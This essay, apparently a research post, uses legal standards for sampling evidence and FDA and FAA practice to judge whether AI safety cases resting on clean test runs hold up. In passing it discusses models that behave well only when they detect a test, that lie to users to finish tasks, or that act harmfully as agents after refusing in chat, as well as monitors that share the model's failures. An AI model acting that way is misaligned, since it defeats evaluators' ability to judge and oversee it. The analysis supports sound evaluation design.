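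*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through one customer's decision in detail. The customer is RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write their software. The paper starts with DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme, which DeepMind had made for its own internal use. The argument did not carry over to RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues withdrew the part about oversight that RobotCorp had inherited from DeepMind. They also had to consider code in products RobotCorp had already shipped, because customers may use that code for years, even though a company can switch off the coding agent in minutes.

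RobotCorp is fictional, and the researchers analyzed its decision by role-playing, so the exercise shows how a safety case can fail to transfer but not how often this happens. They also borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood," a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. The 0.03% average may be true enough to predict how many complaints the developer will receive, but it isn't true enough for the laboratory.

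### Are shared weights a common cause?

The laboratory could use the other 9,990 tests if something caused the model to behave alike in all four contexts. The obvious candidate is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are the same wherever customers use it.

This is a better argument than the women at Wal-Mart had. *Instant Analysis* (Blackman, 2011) quotes Scalia's example of a claim that a court could resolve for everyone at once, which was bias "on the part of the same supervisor." Wal-Mart had thousands of supervisors, whereas the developer could argue that its one model is equivalent to a single supervisor shared by every customer.

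But a model's response depends on the request, the customer's instructions, the tools and anything the model has stored from earlier work, as well as on the weights. The same weights can therefore produce careful answers in chat and reckless commands in a laboratory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young provide evidence of this risk, since models often carried out harmful requests as agents after refusing them in chat.

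Kaur argues that a harm rate depends both on the model and on how testers try to provoke the harm, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur also shows that a clean run is not evidence about a different mix of uses unless something links the two, as with the bank's untested Spanish-speaking customers. The laboratory has much the same problem, because instrument commands make up 0.1% of the tests but all of its use.

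The link between test prompts and real use can be weak even for widely used tests. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers type.

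In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the women suing Wal-Mart had convincingly proved only one companywide policy, which was to give local managers discretion. The Court did not believe that so many managers would use that discretion in the same way "without some common direction." A general-purpose model raises a similar difficulty because developers train it to adapt to each customer's instructions. Identical weights therefore do not establish that the model behaves alike for different customers, and the developer needs evidence that it does.

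One kind of evidence would be a record of how failure rates in different contexts have moved together. Suppose that in each of the developer's last five models, the medical failure rate was at most three times the chat rate. If that also holds for the new model, the 9,000 chat tests limit its medical rate to about 0.1%, far below 1.6%. But five models are so few that, by the zero-failure formula, even a record with no exceptions is compatible with a 45% chance that the next model will be one. A change in training methods could make the record even less reliable.

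A safeguard that works the same way everywhere would be a stronger link. In *Duran*, the California Supreme Court said that a consistently applied policy or uniform job requirements could support a finding about a whole class. For the model, the equivalent might be software that blocks every instrument command until a technician approves it, whatever the model has written. A filter that scans the model's output for danger is less convincing, because it may detect a dangerous English sentence but miss a dangerous sequence of valve settings. The developer would have to test the filter separately in each context.

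If the model lies to a chat user to finish a task, the laboratory has good reason to suspect that it might also lie about an experiment, because the same weights are used in both settings. A clean record in chat is weaker evidence that the model is safe in other settings, because some kinds of misbehavior may appear only when it has tools or a long task.

### Why 10,000 tests?

The trial judge in *Duran* chose a sample of 20 without knowing how much the loan officers differed. The number was convenient and manageable, but the California Supreme Court remarked, "The same could be said of a sample of one." A sample of 10,000 in a safety case would be just as arbitrary if the developer chose it because it was a round number.

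The developer also chose to draw the tests in proportion to use. Suppose people use the model 10 million times a day. If failures in every context reached their ceiling, chat, coding and medicine would each produce about 3,000 failures a day, and laboratories about 2,600. Proportional sampling therefore limits the number of failures almost equally in every context, even though a ruined batch of vaccine matters more than a bad film recommendation. The developer should have decided how much harm a failure could do in each context before dividing up the tests.

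A pilot study is harder to design for a model that rarely fails, because the pilot may contain no failures to compare. The developer could run the pilot on an older model that did fail, or have graders score how close each answer came to failing. Suppose the 190 medical conversations came from 19 clinics, ten from each, and each clinic wrote its own instructions for the model. If an older model's failures had a correlation of 0.3 within clinics, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 190 conversations would be worth about 51 independent ones, and the ceiling on the medical failure rate would be about 5.7% instead of 1.6%. The developer would learn more by testing additional clinics than by testing more conversations from the same 19.

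A sample can also become unrepresentative after it is drawn. The judge in *Duran* dropped a loan officer for having unusual duties, which made the sample look more uniform than the one originally drawn. Suppose the developer drew 12 laboratory tests but discarded two because the simulated instrument behaved strangely. If the model would have failed both, the ceiling for laboratories is 44%, not 26%. The developer can avoid this problem by writing down, before the run, what makes a test invalid, and by replacing invalid tests at random without looking at the model's answers.

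The California Supreme Court also warned that a sample that was representative at first may become less so. Suppose a new product raises laboratory automation from 0.1% of use to 1%. If the model fails in 26% of laboratory runs, those failures alone would amount to 0.26% of all use, nearly nine times the developer's headline figure, without any change to the model. A developer whose safety case rests on an average should therefore state how far the mix of uses can shift before new tests are needed.

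These cases give little guidance on how precise an estimate must be. In *Bell*, a California appeals court held that a 32% margin of error was so large that the resulting award violated due process. A test run with no failures gives no estimate from which to calculate such a percentage, so the developer has to set a limit on the failure rate instead.

### What an opponent would need

The bank in *Duran* had the right to challenge the statistical model that the loan officers relied on, and Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is probably reliable. A safety case often has no opponent, so the developer has to appoint someone to challenge it, perhaps a regulator, an outside reviewer or the laboratory's own safety officer.

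That person needs enough detail to redo the calculation. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the exact number of tests and failures, what counts as one test, how many answers the testers took per prompt, and how strongly results within a group of similar tests are related. Developers seldom publish this much. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that gave the exact number of both failures and tests. None of the documents gave the information about related tests that a reader would need to interpret the results.

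The opponent must also be able to present evidence from outside the sample, as the bank tried to do with its 75 sworn statements. Suppose a reviewer runs 40 laboratory tests and the model fails two. The developer's ten clean tests don't refute her result, because a model with a 5% failure rate would pass ten in a row about 60% of the time. Her 40 tests are also more informative. The developer should add her result to the safety case, along with any incidents that customers have reported.

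Several courts have refused to order disclosure of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. A developer could similarly argue that a reviewer does not need the model's weights. That argument is reasonable for a claim about failure rates if the reviewer can run the model on tests she has chosen, with the same tools that customers use. It is much less reasonable if the safety case relies on the model's internal activity, which she could not examine without deeper access.

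Publishing all the test prompts would let developers train later models on them, so Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep some tests under controlled access. Kaur also suggests that developers register the kinds of harm, target failure rates, sampling plan and decision rule before the evaluation. A reviewer could then tell whether the developer had planned 10,000 tests from the start or had stopped after a lucky run.

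The manager who approves the release should also be able to challenge the evidence. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they can explain a safety argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. A manager who understood the developer's case could estimate that the laboratory ceiling would rise to about 31% if two of the ten tests turned out to be invalid. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind of understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

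### Who should bear the doubt?

Medicare usually demands repayment of the low end of its overpayment estimate, and one good reason is that its contractor chose the sample size. An AI developer also chooses how many tests to run, so by the same reasoning it should plan for the high end of the estimated failure rate, which is 26% for laboratories.

If the developer got the benefit of the doubt instead, it would have no reason to test much. The low end of the estimate after a clean run is always zero, so a developer with one clean test would be in the same position as a developer with a million. Using the high end gives the developer a reason to keep testing, because ten more clean laboratory tests would lower the high end to 14%, and 90 more would lower it to 3%. The confidence level matters less. At the 90% level that Medicare uses, the high end after ten tests would still be 21%.

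Medicare's rule on missing records would carry over too. A developer could count a test as a failure whenever its graders cannot tell what the model did.

Existing AI rules do not go this far. Ziosi and colleagues write that some regulatory frameworks require companies to explain, in a report on the model, why they are proceeding with deployment. This requirement doesn't settle what should happen if the explanation leaves it unclear whether the model is safe to deploy.

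The developer might reply that ten laboratory tests are the best it can do, because hardly anyone has used the model in a laboratory. It might ask for the leniency that the U.S. Supreme Court showed the pottery workers in *Mt. Clemens*. But those workers lacked records that their employer should have kept. With AI, the developer usually holds the logs and often decides how long to keep them. The same leniency would more naturally help a laboratory that could only estimate how many failures it had suffered because the developer had deleted the logs.

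*Mt. Clemens* also relaxed the standard of proof only for the amount of unpaid work, and the California Supreme Court concluded that the decision does not justify using a sample to prove an employer's liability. The laboratory would likewise have to prove that the model had failed before it could estimate how often. The developer's case depends entirely on whether the model fails too often, so relaxing the standard of proof for how often it fails would excuse the developer from proving its case.

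Developers do not always have the records, because some customers run the model on their own computers and others have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs. If a hospital had promised to keep logs for the developer and then lost them, the developer could fairly ask for some leniency in a dispute with that hospital. But a developer that released its weights knowing it would never see the logs is itself responsible for not having them. Before a release, the records usually do not exist yet, so nobody has deprived the developer of them.

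### A better sample and a smaller claim

The developer could divide the same 10,000 tests equally among the four contexts. With 2,500 clean tests in each, every context's ceiling would be 0.12%, which is much lower than before for the laboratory. But the ceiling for all use together would rise from 0.03% to about 0.11%, because chat makes up 90% of use and would have far fewer tests.

If the developer will release the model in whichever contexts pass, it needs ceilings that hold for all four at once, which are higher. With the Bonferroni correction, 2,500 clean tests in each context give a ceiling of 0.18% for each. In the original sample, the correction raises the ceilings to about 0.05% for chat, 0.55% for coding, 2.3% for medicine and 35% for laboratories.

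A smaller claim is also easier to prove. Suppose the developer decides that it can accept at most one serious failure in 1,000 uses. It cannot use any of the legal tests to determine whether that limit is right. Realistic laboratory tests are slow and expensive, so it leaves laboratories out of the release for now. Medical failures clustered by clinic in the pilot, so the developer samples only two conversations from each of about 2,660 clinics, which reduces the design effect to 1.3. For simplicity, assume that chat and coding failures do not cluster.

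| Context | Clean tests in the first sample | Ceiling for that context alone | Clean tests in the new sample | Ceiling for all three contexts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 9,000 | 0.03% | 4,093 | 0.1% |
| Coding | 800 | 0.37% | 4,093 | 0.1% |
| Medical advice | 190 | 5.7% after clustering | 5,321 | 0.1% after clustering |
| Laboratory automation | 10 | 26% | None | No claim |

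The new sample needs 13,507 tests, about a third more than the first. A clinic considering the model can now rely on the medical tests alone, as *Tyson* would require. The developer makes every clinic use an approved set of instructions and tools to link the clinics it tested with those it did not. This requirement is the common policy that was missing in *Wal-Mart*. The safety case no longer covers a clinic that connects the model to its prescribing software without approval.

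The new sample helps the children's clinic but still does not establish the 0.1% limit for it. If children appear as often as before, the sample has about 336 conversations about them instead of 12, which lowers the ceiling to roughly 1%. The developer can make children a separate stratum and test more conversations about them, or exclude them from the claim.

To satisfy *Duran* and Rule 702, the developer registers the plan in advance, gives a reviewer the sampling frame and the full results, and lets her run further tests. The developer counts unclear results as failures and treats each ceiling as the failure rate when deciding whether to release the model, which follows Medicare's approach. The claim expires when the developer changes the model or the approved tools, or when the mix of medical questions shifts beyond a stated limit.

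This plan would reject many good models. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has only about a 66% chance of passing 4,093 tests without a failure, and it has to pass a comparable set of tests in each context. Allowing one failure per context would raise this model's chance of passing each set to about 88%, but would require about 6,050 independent tests per context. The developer has to choose between these plans before it sees any results.

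The laboratory can wait for its own evaluation, which would need 4,380 tests without a failure for all four 0.1% ceilings to hold together. Or the developer could offer it a more limited product, in which the model proposes commands, a technician approves them, and the instrument rejects anything outside a safe range. The safety case would then depend much less on how often the model is wrong. The developer would have to show that the instrument enforces the range, that commands within it are harmless in combination, and that technicians do not simply approve everything the model proposes.

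## Where does the comparison with a lawsuit fail?

A developer could object that these tests do not belong in a safety case. Courts developed them mostly for money disputes about what had already happened to a fixed group of people. A safety case is about what a model will do, sometimes for people who have never used it. Some of these differences make the legal tests too lenient for a safety case, and others may make them too strict.

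### Judging the past and predicting the future

The Storm Lake trial concerned past work by a fixed group of people. Each worker had spent a definite number of minutes putting on and taking off protective gear, although nobody had recorded how many. But a developer's safety claim covers conversations that have not happened yet. A random sample of last month's use cannot include next month's, so the developer also has to argue that the two months will be alike.

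Courts do sometimes make predictions, and they have had to decide how much proof to require. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court heard the case of a man whose mother had asked a court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was mentally ill but disputed that he was probably dangerous. The Court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It said that standard works in criminal cases because the question there concerns "specific, knowable facts," and it doubted that a state could ever prove future danger to that standard. It also rejected the preponderance standard as too weak and settled on "clear and convincing" evidence, which lies between the two.

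A developer might cite this as a reason for leniency, since predicting what a model will do is hard too. That argument is much stronger for a monitored service than for a release of weights, because the Court also relied on the fact that doctors and relatives would keep observing the patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or undo harm done before anyone noticed a problem.

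The law can also express uncertainty about a prediction. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes US commitment rules that require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a person is "likely" to cause serious harm. One scholar interprets such rules as requiring 90% confidence that the true risk is at least 50%. For one risk-assessment tool, meeting that standard required a predicted risk of 65% or more. A zero-failure bound has the same structure, since it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below, say, 0.1%.

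Jellema also discusses a proposal that lawmakers specify the type of crime a court must predict and the period in which it would happen. A safety case should likewise state which failures it covers and for how long. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers also give reviewers a model of the system's deployment environment. A short list of approved uses and an expiry date make the group almost as well defined as a class of workers. These limits are practical for a laboratory tool but hardly for a general chatbot.

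Predictions have an advantage over verdicts about the past because a developer can check its forecast against what happens after release, as OpenAI did. The court never found out how long the untimed workers at Storm Lake had really taken.

### What a wrong answer costs

The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington* that the parties to an ordinary suit over money "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion." It thought they should not share it equally when one side could suffer a much greater injury. Releasing an unsafe model may do far more damage than delaying a safe one, so a safety case that is merely more likely right than wrong may not be enough.

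A short calculation shows how much more certainty the developer needs. Let p be the probability that the model is safe, H the cost of releasing an unsafe model, and D the cost of delaying a safe one. The expected cost of releasing the model is (1 − p) × H, and the expected cost of delaying it is p × D. Releasing it is the cheaper choice if

p > H / (H + D)

Suppose "safe" means a failure rate below 0.1%, the tests are representative, and the person judging them starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible. The number of clean tests needed is then:

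| Cost of an unsafe release, compared with a needless delay | Required probability that the model is safe | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | About 700 |
| 10 times | 91% | About 2,400 |
| 100 times | 99% | About 4,600 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | About 6,900 |

The calculation is crude because it treats a model that fails 0.11% of the time as unsafe and one that fails 0.09% of the time as safe. But it shows that when the cost ratio rises a thousandfold, the number of tests rises only tenfold.

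It is much harder to be sure enough that the tests are valid. Suppose there is a 1% chance that they reveal nothing, perhaps because the model recognizes them, and that in this case the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. Then the probability that the model is safe cannot exceed 99.5%, however many tests it passes. That would be enough to justify release if an unsafe release were 100 times as bad as a delay, but not if it were 1,000 times as bad.

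Jellema traces this formula to a 1967 analysis of criminal trials, which gave 91% on the assumption that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal. Critics object that the formula leaves out the value of correct decisions. If a correct release is worth 1, a needless delay −1, an unsafe release −10 and a correct delay 0, the required probability is 83%. For a model release, though, most of the harm from a needless delay is the loss of the benefits that a correct release would have brought. If D already includes those benefits, counting them separately would count them twice, and 91% is the better figure.

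People also disagree about the ratio. Jellema cites a survey about restraints in psychiatric hospitals, in which the median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. By the formula, the patient would want to be 99.3% sure that restraints were necessary, and the doctor only 12.5% sure. A developer that loses revenue with every week of delay may disagree just as sharply with the people a failure would hurt, so it should not set the ratio alone.

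Someone should also set the ratio before the results are known. Jellema recommends adjusting the assumed costs until they produce a reasonable standard. In his example of preventive detention, the first set of costs implied that a 10% risk of violence was enough to detain someone. He thought this far too low and revised the costs until the threshold was about 50%. This is a sensible way for a legislature to examine its values, but a developer could use the same procedure to lower the standard until its model passed.

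Regulators have set public limits for other technologies. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), US nuclear rules require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, sets no specific limit.

Even in court, the best standard of proof may depend on more than the harm errors cause. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that it depends on how well the standard deters harmful conduct and how much useful conduct it discourages. A strict standard for safety cases might deter developers from training a dangerous model, or from building a useful one. The calculation above misses both effects because it starts with a finished model.

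### Which limits are about evidence?

Some of the courts' limits on sampling protect people's rights and have little to do with how much a sample proves. One test is whether a legislature could remove the limit without making the evidence worse. Bone notes that one objection to sampling, that it may let federal courts alter state law, disappears in state court. The sample would be equally accurate in either court, so the objection is not about evidence.

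The same is true of the Rules Enabling Act, the US statute that stops procedural rules from altering substantive rights. The Supreme Court relied on it when it rejected "Trial by Formula" in *Wal-Mart*. Congress could amend the act, but that would not make the 21 witnesses in *Duran* representative.

| Limit on class proof | What it mainly concerns | Does it apply to a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
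| A jury must decide each person's claim | Rights | No |
| Uninjured people may not collect damages | Rights | No, though an average can still hide a group at high risk |
| The defendant may contest individual claims | Both | Partly: someone must be able to present contrary results |
| Something besides the sample must connect the group | Evidence | Yes |
| The sample must be unbiased and precise enough | Evidence | Yes |

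The main test in *Tyson Foods* fits neither category neatly. Justice Kennedy derived it from the Rules Enabling Act, reasoning that evidence a worker could have relied on when suing alone does not become improper just because the workers sue together. The act does not apply to a developer. But a court applying the test must decide whether evidence about some members of a group reveals anything about another member, and a laboratory choosing a model needs to know the same thing.

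The rights at stake also belong to different people. In a class action, the plaintiffs use a sample to take money from a defendant who objects. In a safety case, the developer uses a sample to get permission to do something it wants to do, and the people who would be harmed by a mistake usually have no part in the decision. Bone's process-oriented objection, that people have a right to take part in deciding their own cases, is a reason to give those people or a regulator a say, but it does not determine how many tests the developer should run.

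Bone also distinguishes lawsuits from government audits of organizations that benefit from a public program. Courts had already accepted sampling in those audits. A developer applying for approval resembles a Medicare provider because it has chosen to seek a benefit. If a regulator relied on a sample showing that the developer's model was unsafe, the developer would therefore have a weaker complaint than Wal-Mart's.

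### The Blue Bus problem

Courts hesitate to hold someone liable on group statistics alone, even when the statistics make it likely that the person is responsible. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a well-known example in which a bus injures someone. In one version, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus was the company's is the same in both versions, yet a court would accept the testimony and typically refuse to find against the company on its market share alone.

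In another example, only ten of the 1,000 spectators at a stadium bought tickets. If the owner sues one spectator, John, there is a 99% chance that he did not pay, but it still seems wrong to find against him on that basis alone.

The same objection mostly doesn't apply to safety cases, though if it did, 10,000 clean tests might be very weak evidence. A court has to decide about one bus or one spectator, while a safety case usually makes a claim about a rate. The stadium's figures are excellent evidence of how much money the owner lost, just as a good sample is evidence of how often a model fails. The objection applies more strongly to a developer's argument that its new model must be safe because 95 of the last 100 models were.

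Enoch and colleagues use sensitivity to explain the difference between the witness and the market share. A belief is sensitive if its holder would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the market shares would have been the same.

A clean test run can support some beliefs that are sensitive and others that are not. Suppose a model passes 10,000 representative tests without a failure. The belief that it fails less than 1% of the time is sensitive, because a model that failed that often would almost certainly have failed at least one test. But the belief that it never fails is not sensitive, because a model that failed once in a million uses would still have about a 99% chance of a clean run.

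A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test would also produce a clean run whether or not it was safe. This is probably the most serious failure of the comparison with wage cases. A worker might dawdle in front of an expert's camera, but sampling could not change the minutes he had worked in earlier years. A model produces the behavior in question during the test itself. Courts also deal with people who have reasons to mislead them, and can look for records from before the dispute began. A developer can similarly use logs of ordinary use, or tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. But the developer has to show that the model can't tell the difference, which no wage expert had to show about a worker's past hours.

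Enoch and colleagues defend the courts' hesitation on the basis of incentives, and do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children, one with better philosophical credentials and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. Their argument about incentives is that if John will lose the case whether or not he buys a ticket, the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a developer whose approval depended on the industry's average record would gain little by making its own model safer.

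Ross, another philosopher, rejects blanket criticism of verdicts based on statistics and thinks we should reconsider the usual intuition about the Blue Bus. Developers and regulators need to ask whether the test results would have been different if the model were unsafe, and they can do so without settling whether statistical evidence is a problem in general.

### Are the legal tests too strict?

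A developer could also object that the courts' tests are too strict for safety evaluations. A safety case can combine evaluations with safeguards, monitoring after release and knowledge of the model's internals, so the sample does not have to prove safety by itself.

Courts consider a sample together with other evidence. In the Third Circuit's nursing home case, documents and a regional consultant supported the testimony of 14 employees about their lunch breaks. A safety case could similarly use a small sample if other evidence made up for its weakness, but it is difficult to work out how much the other evidence adds.

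Suppose a model issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 uses, and a monitor missed one in 100 of the dangerous commands that testers wrote. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 uses. But if the monitor is a copy of the model, it may approve a command for the same reason the model issued it. In the worst case, dangerous commands would still get through once in 1,000 uses.

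Aircraft engineers once hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. They also describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

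A long test without a joint failure does not show that the versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested the system for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

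The AI developer can avoid assuming independence by testing the monitor on dangerous commands that the model actually issued. If the monitor catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate is at most about 1% at 95% confidence, which supports the combined figure of one in 100,000. But if the model issues one dangerous command per 1,000 uses, collecting 300 of them would take about 300,000 uses. Testing the model and monitor together would establish the same limit after roughly the same number of tests without a failure. The developer could save time by searching for dangerous commands, but then it would have to show that those it found resembled the rest.

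The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real outcomes. A developer that has done this checking deserves credit for its safeguards, but merely listing them does not justify leniency.

### Approving a drug

Drug regulators also have to predict what a product will do to people outside the test, often without fully understanding how it works. In February 2026, two senior officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. They write that the confirmatory evidence can include an understanding of the drug's mechanism, animal studies, data on similar drugs and evidence from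 ordinary medical practice. This looks much like the combination of evidence that AI developers want regulators to accept.

The FDA may still require a second trial if a drug's mechanism is "nebulous," if the first trial measured a substitute for the outcome that matters, or if the first trial was flawed, according to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. A safety case for a general-purpose model would usually meet the first two conditions, because nobody can fully explain how such a model works and many evaluations measure proxies for dangerous behavior. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former FDA leaders were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the single-trial policy.

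The FDA's later draft guidance says that confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to replace a second trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) adds that the usual statistical threshold, which about 2.5% of ineffective drugs pass by chance, may be too weak if the drug seemed unlikely to work before it was tested.

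Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, and a trial passes 90% of those that work and 2.5% of those that don't. About 90 effective drugs and 22 ineffective ones pass, so roughly one in five that pass is ineffective. If the drugs that pass go through a second, independent trial, fewer than 1% of those that pass again are ineffective. An AI developer could get similar protection by having a different team evaluate the model with different tests. Doubling the size of the first evaluation would not help if it had a hidden flaw.

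Medicine's approach works less well for rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Unlike a drug, a model may also respond differently when it detects that it is being tested. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks.

### Certifying an aircraft

Aviation handles severe harms better. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, allows a lower probability of failure as the consequences get worse. A major failure, which might significantly reduce safety margins, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a small number of people, and once in a billion for a catastrophic one. A safety case could also set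 lower limits for worse failures, instead of a single acceptable rate for everything from a bad film recommendation to a ruined batch of vaccine.

In addition to using probabilities, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, with narrow exceptions. It treats multiple failures as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Under that rule, a laboratory that uses a model to write dangerous instrument commands could not rely on a copy of the same model to check them. It would need a safeguard that fails for different reasons, such as an instrument that physically cannot exceed a safe temperature.

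The FAA also makes an exception for some emergency equipment. Evacuations vary so much that the agency has not been able to define scenarios from which a manufacturer could calculate the probability that the equipment will fail, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. An AI regulator could do the same for uses that nobody can sample adequately, for example by requiring a technician's approval before a model operates a new kind of instrument.

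Aviation regulation is still a poor guide to how a language model will answer an unfamiliar question. Engineers can trace many aircraft failures to particular components, but a developer often can't say which part of a model caused a bad answer. Medicine's reliance on trials and limited approvals suits that kind of uncertainty better. The FAA's rules are better for failures that could kill many people, because they do not let a manufacturer excuse a single point of failure by estimating that its probability is low.

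The FAA's guidance excludes sabotage from the external events it covers, and drug trials do not have to account for deception by the drug, because a drug cannot change its behavior to pass. AI evaluations have to consider both problems, since attackers may search for a model's rare failures and the model may behave differently when it detects a test. A lawsuit is the better comparison in this respect, because judges and lawyers expect that some of the evidence may come from someone trying to mislead them.
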